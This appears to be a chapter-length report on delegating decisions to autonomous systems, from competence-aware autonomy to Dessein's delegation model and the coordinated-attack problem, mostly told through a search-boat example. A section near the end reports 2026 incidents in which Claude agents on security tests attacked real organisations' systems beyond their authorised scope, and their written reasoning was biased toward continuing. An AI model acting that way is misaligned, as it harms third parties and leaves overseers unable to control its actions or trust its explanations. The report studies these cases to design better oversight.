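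| Level | The person's part | What the machine can learn from | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Performs the action | No feedback signal | 10 |
| 1, verified | Approves or rejects it beforehand | Approval or disapproval | 2 |
| 2, supervised | Watches and can override | An override, or its absence | 1 |
| 3, unsupervised | None | No feedback signal | 0 |

The model defines competence as the level with the lowest expected total cost:

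χ(s, a) = argmin over *l* of q(s, (a, *l*); λ).

Here *s* is the situation, including the machine's current level of autonomy, *a* is the action, and *l* is the level at which the machine performs it. λ is the true probability of each human reaction, and q is the expected cost of reaching the goal, including the person's effort. In the car simulation, a rejection adds 3 to the cost and an override adds 10. If the person objects with probability *p*, supervised action costs about 1 + 10*p* and asking first costs about 2 + 3*p*, ignoring what happens afterwards. The car should therefore ask first when its estimated probability of an objection is more than one in seven.

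λ is unknown at first, and the machine estimates it from experience. It must get a person's permission before trying a level its current limits forbid, a rule called gated exploration. The starting limits should be tightest where failure would do the most harm. One simulated car, for example, may request approval before it edges into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. Once in that lane, it cannot safely stop to wait for an answer, so a person must watch and be ready to take over.

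In the first experiment, a simulated delivery robot had to cross roads and open doors on a campus. At the start it asked a person to approve 45.8% of its actions and took 41.7% unsupervised. After 150 repetitions of one delivery, it took 87.5% unsupervised and left the rest to the person. It needed about 275 pieces of feedback to choose the best level of autonomy almost everywhere on its route, and about 375 to do so across the whole campus when the deliveries varied.

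*Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) simulated a car driving around Amherst, Massachusetts. On a fixed route, the car improved markedly with fewer than 40 pieces of feedback. On varied routes, it needed roughly twice as much feedback when the simulated person was 80% consistent as when the person was 90% or fully consistent. This is a reason to train supervisors in common standards for approving and overriding.

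A supervisor's correct approvals and refusals can look random if the machine's model omits a feature they depend on. For example, a robot may be able to push doors open but not pull them, while its model does not distinguish the two kinds. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2020) addresses this by having the machine find situations where it predicts feedback badly, then search its other data for a feature that explains the differences in feedback. In the later car simulations, this method found the features that the simulated people were using, such as bad weather or a vehicle waiting behind. Without it, the car could learn to hand over whole classes of decisions that it could have made safely in some conditions.

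The method's main weakness is that the machine learns what its supervisor will allow, so a supervisor who approves reckless crossings will train a reckless boat. The machine also gets no feedback when it acts unsupervised, and may not detect that a worn rudder or a new kind of fishing net means it is no longer competent. Regular spot checks would help with both problems, especially if somebody other than the usual supervisor did some of them. The published results use simulated people, and early tests on a real vehicle prototype showed that even experts struggle to specify every feature that matters. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) extended the model to several operators and to operators whose behaviour changes over time.

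### A manager that learns whom to put in charge

Software outside the pair can also make the choice. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, trained an AI manager to decide whether a human or a software driver should control a car. The manager intervenes only when the car breaks a limit on speed or distance from other vehicles, and then chooses who drives next. It learns by reinforcement, meaning trial and error with rewards and penalties. It gains a reward when the car reaches the goal and loses 5 points for speeding, 20 for driving too close and 75 for a collision, so it also learns to choose drivers who rarely make it intervene.

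In tests at a simulated crossroads with two other cars, the manager learned to rely on one driver when that driver made no errors. The gains were larger when both drivers had weaknesses. In one pairing, the simulated human saw poorly outside the headlights at night and the software tended to miss cars of a particular colour. On left turns, the managed team's success rate was over 175% higher than the better driver's alone and 187% higher than with a manager choosing at random. On right turns, the gains were 54% and 110%. However, both drivers were programs in a two-dimensional simulation, and a real person might need several seconds to take the wheel. The manager also acts only after the car has broken a limit, which may be too late.

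*Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) used simple grid worlds where the best possible result can be calculated. In most cases the manager matched or came close to that result in both path length and number of handovers.

In later work, the choice depends on recent events. In simulations for *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), a learned policy becomes more likely to return control to a person after incidents, and more likely to delegate again after a period without them. Over 4,096 simulated runs from each starting point, it scored better than leaving either the AI or the human permanently in charge, but worse than a benchmark with nearly full information. *History Matters* (2026) applies learning to a chain of command, where agent A can delegate to B and B to C. Delegating takes an agent less effort than doing the work itself, so each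 must learn when passing a task down is worthwhile.

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) explains that the machine that performs best alone may not be the best one to delegate to. Suppose half the decisions in a search arise in fog. The supervisor chooses correctly 92% of the time in clear air and 70% in fog. Boat A is correct 85% of the time in both conditions, while boat B is correct 60% of the time in clear air and 95% in fog. Boat A is better alone, averaging 85% against 77.5%. But if the supervisor keeps the clear-air decisions and delegates the fog decisions, the team scores 93.5% with B and 88.5% with A. B is the better choice only if the supervisor can tell from ashore which boats are in fog; otherwise, A is better.

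### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is a US air-defence system whose software tracks and classifies approaching objects. Its operators have very little time to check the classifications. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22–23 March, they hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, they hit a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

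In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world instead of only the known threat from Iraq. The battery queried the aircraft electronically to identify it, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

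The crew were fully trained, but for generic threats and with little attention to false alarms. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. The crew therefore had permission to fire but lacked the information, and the practice in doubting the display, that the decision required.

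The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot in January 2005. It judged the system a substantial success against ballistic missiles, nine of which the Patriot engaged, but found that the system identified friendly aircraft poorly, a weakness that training exercises had already revealed. The board also criticised the system's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks and in which crews learned to trust the software. It called for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training.

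The Patriot was competent at one decision but unreliable at a related one, and the conditions made that unreliability dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each ballistic missile engaged. If the software had misclassified a friendly aircraft on one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong almost a third of the time.

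Rebensky and colleagues reasonably cite the case as an example of overtrust, but the inquiries also found faults in the classification criteria, the identification equipment and the communications. Even if the same crews had been told to be more sceptical, they would still have had one minute and the same poor information.

### Losing skill and awareness

Delegation can also make the superior less competent. The supervisor of the boats learns to recognize difficult obstacles partly by handling easy ones. If the boats handle all the easy ones, the supervisor gets less practice, pays less attention, and has to take over only when something has gone badly wrong.

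Decades of research support this worry. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results when it works but makes people more dependent on it and worse at recovering when it fails. Reliability makes this worse, because people have less reason to watch a machine that rarely errs. The risk is greatest when automation handles a whole function, from gathering information to acting, as a boat often does under subsidiarity. Intermediate levels of automation preserve people's awareness better, but usually not enough to solve the problem, and clearer displays help only once the person is looking at them.

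The best-supported remedy is regular periods of manual work. Experiments have found that these can reduce workload, keep people more engaged during manual control, and help them retain skills. But manual work takes time away from other boats. Suppose the supervisor steers one boat by hand for ten minutes while the fleet refers three decisions a minute. About 30 requests will be waiting at the end. The supervisor can clear only four a minute while three more arrive, so clearing the backlog takes half an hour. At one referral a minute, it takes a little over three minutes. A heavily loaded supervisor should therefore practise in a simulator or between searches.

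Either the operator or the software can decide when to transfer control. Operators who decide for themselves can prepare for the change, and the National Academies report that studies generally favour this arrangement, though the evidence is limited. However, a busy operator may fail to make the switch. If the software decides, *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* warns that abruptly taking control because it infers overload may surprise the pilot and damage later trust.

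A compromise is for software to recommend a takeover and the person to accept or reject it. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study of this arrangement in a flight simulator. Average performance was 64% without help, 81% with an autopilot that the pilot could switch on, and 89% when an AI recommended takeovers. Reported alertness was 2.75 out of 5 without help and 4.37 with the AI recommendations. Participants flew the conditions in that order and then repeated the sequence, so practice may account for some of the gain. The study also measured alertness while the automation was working, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns what happens after it fails.

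A better test would make the automation fail without warning after a long quiet period, then measure how quickly the supervisor notices, understands the situation and makes a sound choice. If that takes 40 seconds and a boat can hit a rock in 15, the team cannot rely on the supervisor to prevent a collision, so the boat must be able to stop by itself.

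## Keeping goals aligned between levels

A boat can have good sensors, pass every skill test and stay within its limits, yet still do something its supervisor would not have wanted. Goal alignment is the degree to which a subordinate, choosing freely, picks what the superior would have wanted given the same information. The information must be the same because a supervisor who disagrees with a boat may not have seen what its camera recorded. A boat that mistakes a swimmer for a buoy lacks skill rather than alignment, and the remedy is more testing or training.

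### How a competent subordinate goes wrong

A subordinate may put its own part of the task ahead of the whole. Suppose boat 5 is two-thirds of the way along its strip when neighboring boat 6 picks up four echoes and cannot check them all before dark. The supervisor would want boat 5 to leave its strip and help, but boat 5's success criteria cover only its own strip, so it ranks finishing the strip first. In Shattuck's field experiment, some company commanders likewise kept to their assigned mission even when a major event nearby threatened the goals of the whole force.

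A subordinate may also pursue a proxy, which is easier to measure than the real goal. The designers can't score boats on finding the raft until one finds it, so they might score the area each boat covers per hour. At 10 knots, the camera spots 90% of the rafts it passes, but at 16 knots only 50%. Speeding up therefore raises the boat's coverage score by 60%, while its chance of finding the raft in the next hour falls by about a ninth. The supervisor has no reason to worry, because the coverage score is rising.

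Finally, the subordinate may misread the intent. A supervisor who writes "Find the raft before dark" means the search is urgent. If the boat's software treats sunset as the time to stop, the boat turns for home even with an unchecked echo two kilometres ahead. Timing is a separate problem, since boats that have each read their orders correctly can still clash if some are following an older version of the intent.

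A bad choice often fits more than one of these explanations. A boat may ignore echoes just outside its strip because turning aside would lower its coverage score, or because it interpreted "search strip 4" as "stay in strip 4". Engineers can rerun the decision in simulation, changing first the score and then the wording of the order, to see which change makes the boat turn aside.

### How much misalignment a superior can accept

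Economists have a standard model of delegation to someone who knows more than the superior but has slightly different goals. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) used it to examine when a superior should hand over the decision and when to ask for advice and then decide.

Suppose a strip is 10 kilometres long and the raft is equally likely to be anywhere along it. Let θ be the raft's position, from 0 at the seaward end to 1 at the end nearest the harbour. The boat has the value of θ, but the supervisor does not. The supervisor wants the boat to start its close search at θ, but the boat's objective puts too much weight on saving fuel, so it favours starting at θ + *b*. If *b* is 0.1, that is one kilometre too close to the harbour. The loss is the square of the distance between θ and the actual starting point.

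If the supervisor delegates, the boat starts at θ + *b* and the loss is always *b*², or 0.010. If the supervisor decides without consulting the boat, the best choice is the middle of the strip, and the average loss is

∫₀¹ (θ − ½)² dθ = 1/12, or about 0.083.

The supervisor can also ask the boat where the raft is and then choose. In the model, the subordinate cares about the result and words its report to influence it. If the supervisor believed exact positions, the boat would add a kilometre to each one, and a supervisor who expected this would stop believing them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the better-informed party then reports, in effect, only which of several intervals contains the true value.

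With *b* = 0.1, there are at most two intervals, from 0 to 3 kilometres and from 3 to 10. The supervisor sends the boat to the middle of whichever it reports, at 1.5 or 6.5 kilometres. The boundary falls at 3 kilometres because a boat that knows the raft is exactly there would like to start at 4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it gains nothing by misreporting. The average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. In general, with *N* intervals it is

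1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3,

where the most informative report uses the largest whole number *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

| Bias *b* | Boat decides | Supervisor decides on the boat's report | Supervisor decides uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

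The boat's bias still adds to the supervisor's loss when the supervisor asks for a report instead of delegating. With two intervals, the formula gives a loss of *b*² + 1/48, where *b*² equals the whole loss from delegating and 1/48 is the extra loss because the report is vague. With more intervals, the part that depends on *b* is larger. Delegation is therefore better whenever the report contains any information, which requires *b* to be below 0.25. Above that, the supervisor has to choose between delegating to a biased boat and guessing. Guessing becomes better when *b*² exceeds 1/12, at a bias of about 0.289, or 2.9 kilometres.

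The limit depends on how much the supervisor already knows. If a flare has narrowed the raft's position to a three-kilometre stretch, guessing the middle of that stretch loses only 0.0075 on average, so the supervisor should choose the starting point, even though the boat is no more biased than before. Dessein concludes more generally that a superior should delegate unless the conflict of goals is large relative to the superior's uncertainty.

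Later work has found exceptions. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* adds a middle level, so that a minister hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. For some degrees of disagreement, the minister does better to keep the decision than to delegate it. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the expert choose what to find out. An expert who will make the decision learns what serves its own preferred action, but one who has to persuade someone else may gather information useful to both. When that happens, advice is better than delegation.

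### What carries over to machines

The subordinate in Dessein's model distorts its reports to influence the supervisor's decision. A conventional boat has no software for doing this and transmits the position its sensors measured. A truthful report would let the supervisor choose θ exactly, so the only remaining losses come from delay and from detail the report omits. The case for delegating to a biased boat is therefore weaker than the case for delegating to an equally biased person. With *b* = 0.1, the supervisor should take the decision back if the combined loss from delay and missing detail is less than 0.010.

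A veto also does less harm when the subordinate is truthful. Dessein found that a superior who keeps a right of veto typically does worse than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict of goals is extreme. That result depends on the subordinate tailoring proposals to get them past the veto, so it isn't an argument against command by negation for a truthful boat. Such a boat proposes the same course whether or not anyone can veto it, and the only drawback of the veto is the time and attention it takes.

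In 2014, Miller wrote that machines had never, "to date at least", tried to make a supervisor believe they were complying while they pursued other goals. This is still a safe assumption for a planner with fixed rules and a complete sensor log, but it is less safe for a language model that explains its own choices.

A machine's "bias" is an error in its objective. If every boat starts its search one kilometre too close to the harbour, an engineer can correct the fuel penalty that afternoon, but nobody can do the same for a coxswain who dislikes going far out. The most important errors are therefore the unnoticed ones, especially if they vary with the situation. When the bias varies, the average loss from delegating is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias.

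Suppose a boat's bias is 0.02 in nine decisions out of ten but 0.6 in the tenth, when fuel is low. Its average loss is 0.036, six times the loss of about 0.006 that its average bias of 0.078 would imply. Nearly all of the loss comes from the low-fuel decisions, where the boat loses 0.36, more than four times as much as a supervisor who guesses. The supervisor should take over the low-fuel decisions until somebody fixes the objective, and leave the rest with the boat.

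Deimen and Szalay's concern about what an expert chooses to learn applies even to a machine that reports truthfully. A boat whose goal is to finish its strip points its camera along the strip. It can accurately report everything its camera captured and still have missed the raft, because the camera never pointed to the side.

When several members are well informed, the superior must also choose which of them decides. *Delegation in Teams* (Arve and Honryo, 2025) describes a trade-off between choosing a decision-maker whose goals are close to the other members', which improves communication, and limiting the harm from that decision-maker's own bias. If the boats in a group all report truthfully to one another, closeness to the other members' goals matters much less, and authority over the group should go to the boat whose objective is closest to the supervisor's.

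### Stating purpose and priorities

The simplest protection is to give the reason along with the task. Boat 5 has grounds for helping its neighbour if its order is "Search strip 4, so that every likely echo in the area gets a check before dark" rather than just "Search strip 4", provided the planner scores its options against the purpose as well as the strip. According to Holder, US Army orders also include the intent of the commander two levels up, so that subordinates can fit their actions into the larger plan. Under the same practice, the boats would have the rescue coordinator's intent as well as the supervisor's.

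Shattuck's experiment offers some support for this. Company commanders whose responses matched their superior's intent had referred to the intent statement, while those whose responses did not match generally had not. This correlation may not be causal, since better officers may both read orders more carefully and make better decisions.

A statement of purpose should also cover what would show that the plan is failing. Holder describes work by Builder and colleagues, who asked what a commander would have had to tell subordinates before a battle so that they would later act in line with the commander's idea of it. Their answer includes what the enemy will probably do, signs that the idea is flawed, and a fallback plan. For the boats, the supervisor might add, "If nobody has found wreckage by 15:00, our estimate of the drift is probably wrong." A boat that has found nothing by then would have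 reason to reconsider its search area instead of searching it again. Builder and colleagues thought that complete statements were rare, if they existed at all.

Purposes can conflict, so the supervisor also has to set priorities. The most direct evidence for this is an experiment by Winner and colleagues, in which stated priorities produced closer agreement than prescribed actions. The experiment tested people, but Holder suggests that explicit priorities could also guide robots and help operators understand what the robots are doing. Soldiers Holder consulted could easily discuss choices such as staying in contact with the enemy or going back for a wounded comrade.

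Giving a machine only a ranking of goals is risky if it applies the ranking literally. If finding the raft always comes before saving fuel, a boat will burn its last litre to improve the chance of finding the raft by a thousandth. A policy that gives each goal a value avoids this. Joint Staff J7 tells commanders to make clear where they will accept risk and who may take how much.

Miller proposes that a machine should warn its supervisor before it starts if its plan would break a rule or priority that everyone takes for granted but the order does not mention. Miller's example is a warning such as "I can do that but I may not come back." A boat could work out while still in harbour that finishing strip 4 would use up its reserve fuel, and ask whether the supervisor accepts this. Asking then causes little disruption, because the search has not started and the supervisor's queue is still short.

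### Restating the intent

In a backbrief, a subordinate presents their own plan to the superior, who can then see whether the subordinate has understood the intent. Repeating the order word for word would show only that the subordinate had heard it. Joint Staff J7 also recommends an earlier check, in which the commander tests a draft on a few readers before issuing it, because what a commander writes and what subordinates read "may be very different".

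Most of the support for backbriefs comes from practice. Holder lists them, along with rehearsals and visits, among the methods commanders use in the field, but gives no measure of how much each one helps. Holder also notes that commanders often lack time for all of them. The evidence on acknowledgement is a little firmer. A review that Holder cites found that people using spoken computer systems become confused and perform worse when the system does not clearly acknowledge what they said.

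A language model can restate almost any order fluently, so its paraphrase is weak evidence of how the boat will behave. The model may describe the intent correctly while the planner works from a mistranslated goal. The supervisor can get better evidence by asking about a specific event and having the planner produce the answer. If the supervisor asks what the boat will do at sunset with one echo still unchecked, and the planned track turns for home, the misreading is obvious. But this method finds only the mistakes that somebody thinks to ask about, so a question about sunset would not reveal that the boat searches too fast.

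Supervisors can also check how a draft order might be read by asking several different language models to interpret it. If one treats "before dark" as a deadline and another as a sign of urgency, the wording needs to change. Models that agree may still all be wrong in the same way, since they learned from much the same text.

These checks matter most when the superior will later be out of reach. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) note that teams of ships and underwater vehicles that hunt for mines usually have plenty of time to prepare but little chance to communicate under water. They conclude that such a team needs shared beliefs about the situation and goals, as well as work agreements that cover unexpected events. The same applies to a boat that may lose its radio link, so the supervisor should resolve doubts about the intent while the boat is still in harbour.

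### Rehearsing conflicts between goals

Rehearsing intent has better evidence behind it than restating it. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) presents a pocket-sized card developed to help US Army company commanders discuss their intent with subordinates. The commander invents a scenario, asks a series of "what if" questions, and compares each answer and the reasoning behind it with their own. One sample scenario starts from the intent "Mission first. People always." and describes a soldier whose marriage is in trouble but who is still performing well, so the two halves of the intent may conflict.

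The researchers tried the method with 166 soldiers in 49 teams of three to five, with one member of each team acting as company commander. Each team spent 45 to 75 minutes on one tactical and one social scenario. Afterwards, the subordinates' answers to a questionnaire matched their leader's significantly more closely than before, and 70% of participants reported learning something about the leader's intent. Average ratings of the method were only moderately positive, at 3.7 out of 5 for usefulness, and leaders varied widely in how well they ran the discussion. In earlier interviews, many commanders had asked one question after another without exploring why an answer did or did not fit their intent.

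The experiment had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether an hour of ordinary conversation would have worked as well. The researchers had also put some of the teams together that day from strangers. Most importantly, the questionnaire measured agreement, and the soldiers made no decisions in the field afterwards. Rehearsal looks promising for human teams, but the experiment does not show how many bad decisions it prevents.

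When a trainer runs an order through the boats' planner, they can use simulated incidents to test these conflicts systematically. Five priorities, such as saving life, keeping the boats, covering the area, saving fuel and staying clear of shipping, make ten pairs that can conflict, and the trainer can write several cases for each. For example, a boat might have to choose between checking a strong echo and keeping enough fuel to get home. The supervisor should write down their own answers before seeing the boat's, because seeing a plausible answer can easily change what they think they wanted.

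### Reviewing decisions afterwards

People can rehearse the conflicts they foresee and find the rest by reviewing events afterward. Holder describes a four-step review process that Rosen and colleagues proposed for human teams. The team reconstructs what happened, diagnoses what went well or badly, agrees on a new shared understanding, and plans what to change. Holder leaves open whether people and robots should do this together or separately.

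A subordinate can get a good result without understanding the intent. In Shattuck's experiment, three of the 17 matching responses matched only by coincidence, because the company commanders had misinterpreted the information. A review should examine the reasons behind successful decisions as well as failed ones. For a boat, this means checking which options it evaluated and how it scored them.

The pattern of disagreements can also reveal the cause. Suppose the supervisor reviews 40 of a boat's decisions with the same information the boat had, and would have chosen differently in eight. If the boat's choice saved fuel in all eight, its objective probably gives too much weight to saving fuel. If some of its choices used too much fuel and others too little, poor estimates of wind or distance are a more likely cause, and changing the objective would not help. The reviewer should include some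 decisions from unusual conditions, or the sample will miss errors like the low-fuel bias.

### AI agents that went too far in 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which AI agents pursued an assigned task far beyond what the people they were working for wanted. The agents, the company's Claude models, were taking security tests in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Their instructions did not specify which systems were in scope and stated that the models had no internet access. A configuration error had left the internet reachable, and the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

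Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. The faults it identified were recklessness, in which a model kept trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm, and biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

One model recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was in scope because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. When investigators reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so clearer limits would probably have helped. They might have helped less with Claude Mythos 5, which continued when the investigators made it more obvious that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another case, a model broke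 into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon the task.

The assessment also gives reason to be cautious about relying on an agent's own explanation. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed everything was a simulation, as their written reasoning repeatedly stated. By September, it had decided that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have based such strong claims on it. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding hours of work were much more likely to recognise real systems. This suggests that a useful check on delegated decisions would be to have a fresh copy judge the evidence without knowing which answer would let the task continue.

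Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the problem because none combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. When the company built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Testing in ordinary conditions can miss an error that appears in unusual ones, as with the boat that was badly biased only when fuel was low.

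None of these rates applies to vehicles. The models worked on attacking computer systems for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a stretch, without Anthropic's usual safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A boat's conventional planner also cannot reason its way to a false conclusion that the ferry lane is closed. But if a language model interprets the supervisor's intent or decides whether a limit applies, it might conclude that the lane is closed because the echo lies on the other side. The fixed check on the boat's authority would still stop the boat, unless the model can change the map that the check uses.

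The boat also needs an acceptable way to hold off and refer a decision. If its objective counts every unchecked echo as a failure, it scores badly for doing so even when it is allowed to do nothing else. The designers should score a justified referral as a success, so that the boat gains nothing by working around its limits.

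## Why a change of intent is hard to synchronise

Even a boat whose goals match the supervisor's can act only on the intent it has received. While all twelve boats have the same intent, their separate decisions fit together with little communication. When the supervisor changes the intent, some boats get the new version before others, and for a while the fleet follows two plans at once.

Suppose the search area consists of strips one kilometre wide, numbered from west to east, with boat 1 in strip 1 and so on up to boat 12. At 15:00, a new drift estimate puts the raft farther east. The supervisor tells every boat to move two strips east, so boat 1 should go to strip 3 and boat 12 to strip 14. The change then goes wrong as follows:

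1. Eleven boats receive the order, but boat 5 misses it because of a radio fault.
2. Boat 7 leaves strip 7, which boat 5 is due to take over.
3. Boat 5 stays in strip 5, as its last order requires.
4. Boat 3 moves into strip 5, which boat 5 should have left.

Strip 5 now has two boats, which may collide, and strip 7 has none. The plan aboard the other eleven boats assigns strip 7 to boat 5, so none of them has a reason to turn aside and search it. An engineer who checked the logs would find no mistake by any boat, because each chose correctly given the information it had.

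A half-finished change can be worse than no change. Let *q* be the probability that a boat misses the order, independently of the others. Strips 13 and 14 each go unsearched if the boat due there misses the order, which has probability *q*. Each of the ten strips from 3 to 12 goes unsearched if the boat due there misses the order and the boat already there leaves, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*). The average number of unsearched strips in the new area is therefore

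2*q* + 10*q*(1 − *q*).

Two strips go unsearched if no boat gets the order, compared with an average of 3.5 if each boat has an even chance of getting it. When *q* is between 0.2 and 1, the supervisor would leave fewer strips unsearched on average by not moving the fleet. This assumes that the raft is equally likely to be in any of the new strips.

Delegation also lets the confusion last longer. A boat that refers every decision contacts the supervisor about every four minutes, and its next request would show that it was in the wrong strip. If it makes two-thirds of its decisions itself, that request comes after twelve minutes on average, and the boat covers 3.7 kilometres in that time at ten knots. If it makes all of them itself, it may never send a request. The supervisor might notice the mistake on the map sooner, but only if the boat's position reports are getting through.

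### The chance that every boat gets the message

If each of the twelve boats gets a message in time with probability 0.95, and the links fail independently, the probability that all twelve get it is 0.95¹², or about 0.54. Nearly half of all changes would therefore fail to reach at least one boat in time.

A second independent attempt makes it much more likely that every boat gets the message. The probability that a boat misses both messages is 0.05², or 0.0025, so all twelve get at least one with probability 0.9975¹², or 0.97. The second message helps only if it arrives before the boats have to act.

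| Boats | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 99% | 99.95% |
| 12 | 54% | 97% | 99.85% |
| 50 | 8% | 88% | 99.38% |

Jamming undermines this calculation because it hits many links at once. Suppose each boat still gets a given message 95% of the time, but a jammer blocks all twelve links in 4% of cases and unrelated faults cause the remaining failures. The first attempt now reaches every boat 85% of the time, up from 54%, because the failures tend to happen together. But repeating the message while the jammer is on achieves nothing, so the chance of reaching every boat never rises above 96%, however many attempts the supervisor makes. After three attempts, the risk of missing at least one boat is more than 25 times what the table implies.

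Partial jamming can be worse than total jamming, which at least leaves the whole fleet on the old plan. A jammer that covers only the western half would keep boats 1 to 6 where they are while boats 7 to 12 move east, leaving strips 7 and 8 empty near the centre of the new search area. An enemy can also choose when to jam, and gains most by doing so just as the orders change. According to *Synchronization and Mission Command*, an essay from the Danish command-and-control software company Systematic, jamming has forced even sophisticated armies back to pencil and paper, runners and bicycles.

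### Why acknowledgements cannot guarantee joint action

The supervisor could tell the boats to wait to move until every boat has confirmed the order. But the supervisor would then need to tell each boat that all the others had confirmed, and to find out whether each boat had received that message. Computer scientists call this the coordinated-attack problem, which Jim Gray described in 1978.

Two generals are camped on separate hills above an enemy in the valley. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour and may get lost or captured. General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, so A will not attack until B's acknowledgement comes back. B knows this, so B will not attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived. A therefore has to acknowledge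 the acknowledgement, and the exchange never ends.

Halpern and Moses (1990) give a short proof in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that no finite number of messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan does guarantee one, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which it can work. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. The plan therefore works with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest possible. The number can't be zero either, because B would then not have heard of the attack.

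Halpern and Moses trace the difficulty to common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If E*φ* means that everyone knows *φ*, common knowledge is

C*φ* = E*φ* and EE*φ* and EEE*φ* and so on.

They prove that if a plan guarantees a joint attack, the generals can attack only when the attack is common knowledge. Each delivered message adds at most one level to the chain. When any message may fail to arrive, exchanging messages cannot make a fact common knowledge unless it would have become so without them. Under a plan that guarantees a joint attack, therefore, neither general ever attacks, even if every messenger gets through.

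The proof assumes that neither general attacks if no message arrives. If they had agreed on a dawn attack before going to their separate hills, they would not need a messenger. The boats can likewise carry out a change at 15:00 if the supervisor planned it in harbour. A change is hard to synchronise when nobody could have planned it, such as one that follows from a new drift estimate.

A general who accepts a small risk of attacking alone has a much easier problem. Halpern and Moses note that a plan can make joint action highly likely, but they leave the details to the reader. For example, A could send three messengers by separate routes and attack regardless, while B attacks if any of them arrives. If each messenger has an independent 5% chance of failing, A attacks alone about once in 8,000 attempts.

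An acknowledgement barely reduces the risk of a lone attack and mostly shifts that risk from A to B. With one messenger and no acknowledgement, A attacks alone 5% of the time. If A instead waits for B's acknowledgement and B attacks on receiving the order, B attacks alone 4.75% of the time, when the order arrives but the acknowledgement does not. The chance of a joint attack also falls, from 95% to about 90%.

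Better links allow stronger guarantees, as this summary of Halpern and Moses's results shows:

| What the links guarantee | What the team can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since any message may be lost | Joint action with high probability |
| Every message arrives eventually | If one member acts, the others eventually do |
| Every broadcast reaches all members within a known interval of one another | All members act within that interval of one another |
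| Every message arrives within a known time, and all members share a clock | All members act at the same moment |

A shared clock can determine whether two parties reach common knowledge. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) gives the example of Alice, who sends Bob a message that is certain to arrive within a time *ε*. If the message does not include the time she sent it, each further level of "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes another *ε*, so the two never reach common knowledge, even if *ε* is a nanosecond. If they share a clock and the message includes its sending time, they reach common knowledge *ε* after that time. The clock does not help if the message might never arrive.

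Teams coordinate every day, although these results seem to imply that they cannot. Fagin and colleagues suggest that people can either treat everything that happens within a short period as simultaneous or settle for a weaker kind of coordination. The boats can usually do either. If they all reach their new strips within five minutes of one another, the brief gaps will rarely matter.

### Which decisions have to change together

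Before choosing how closely to synchronise a change, the supervisor needs to know which decisions depend on one another. Interdependence analysis identifies these dependencies task by task. For each task, designers ask who relies on the result and what team members must be able to observe, predict or direct in one another's work.

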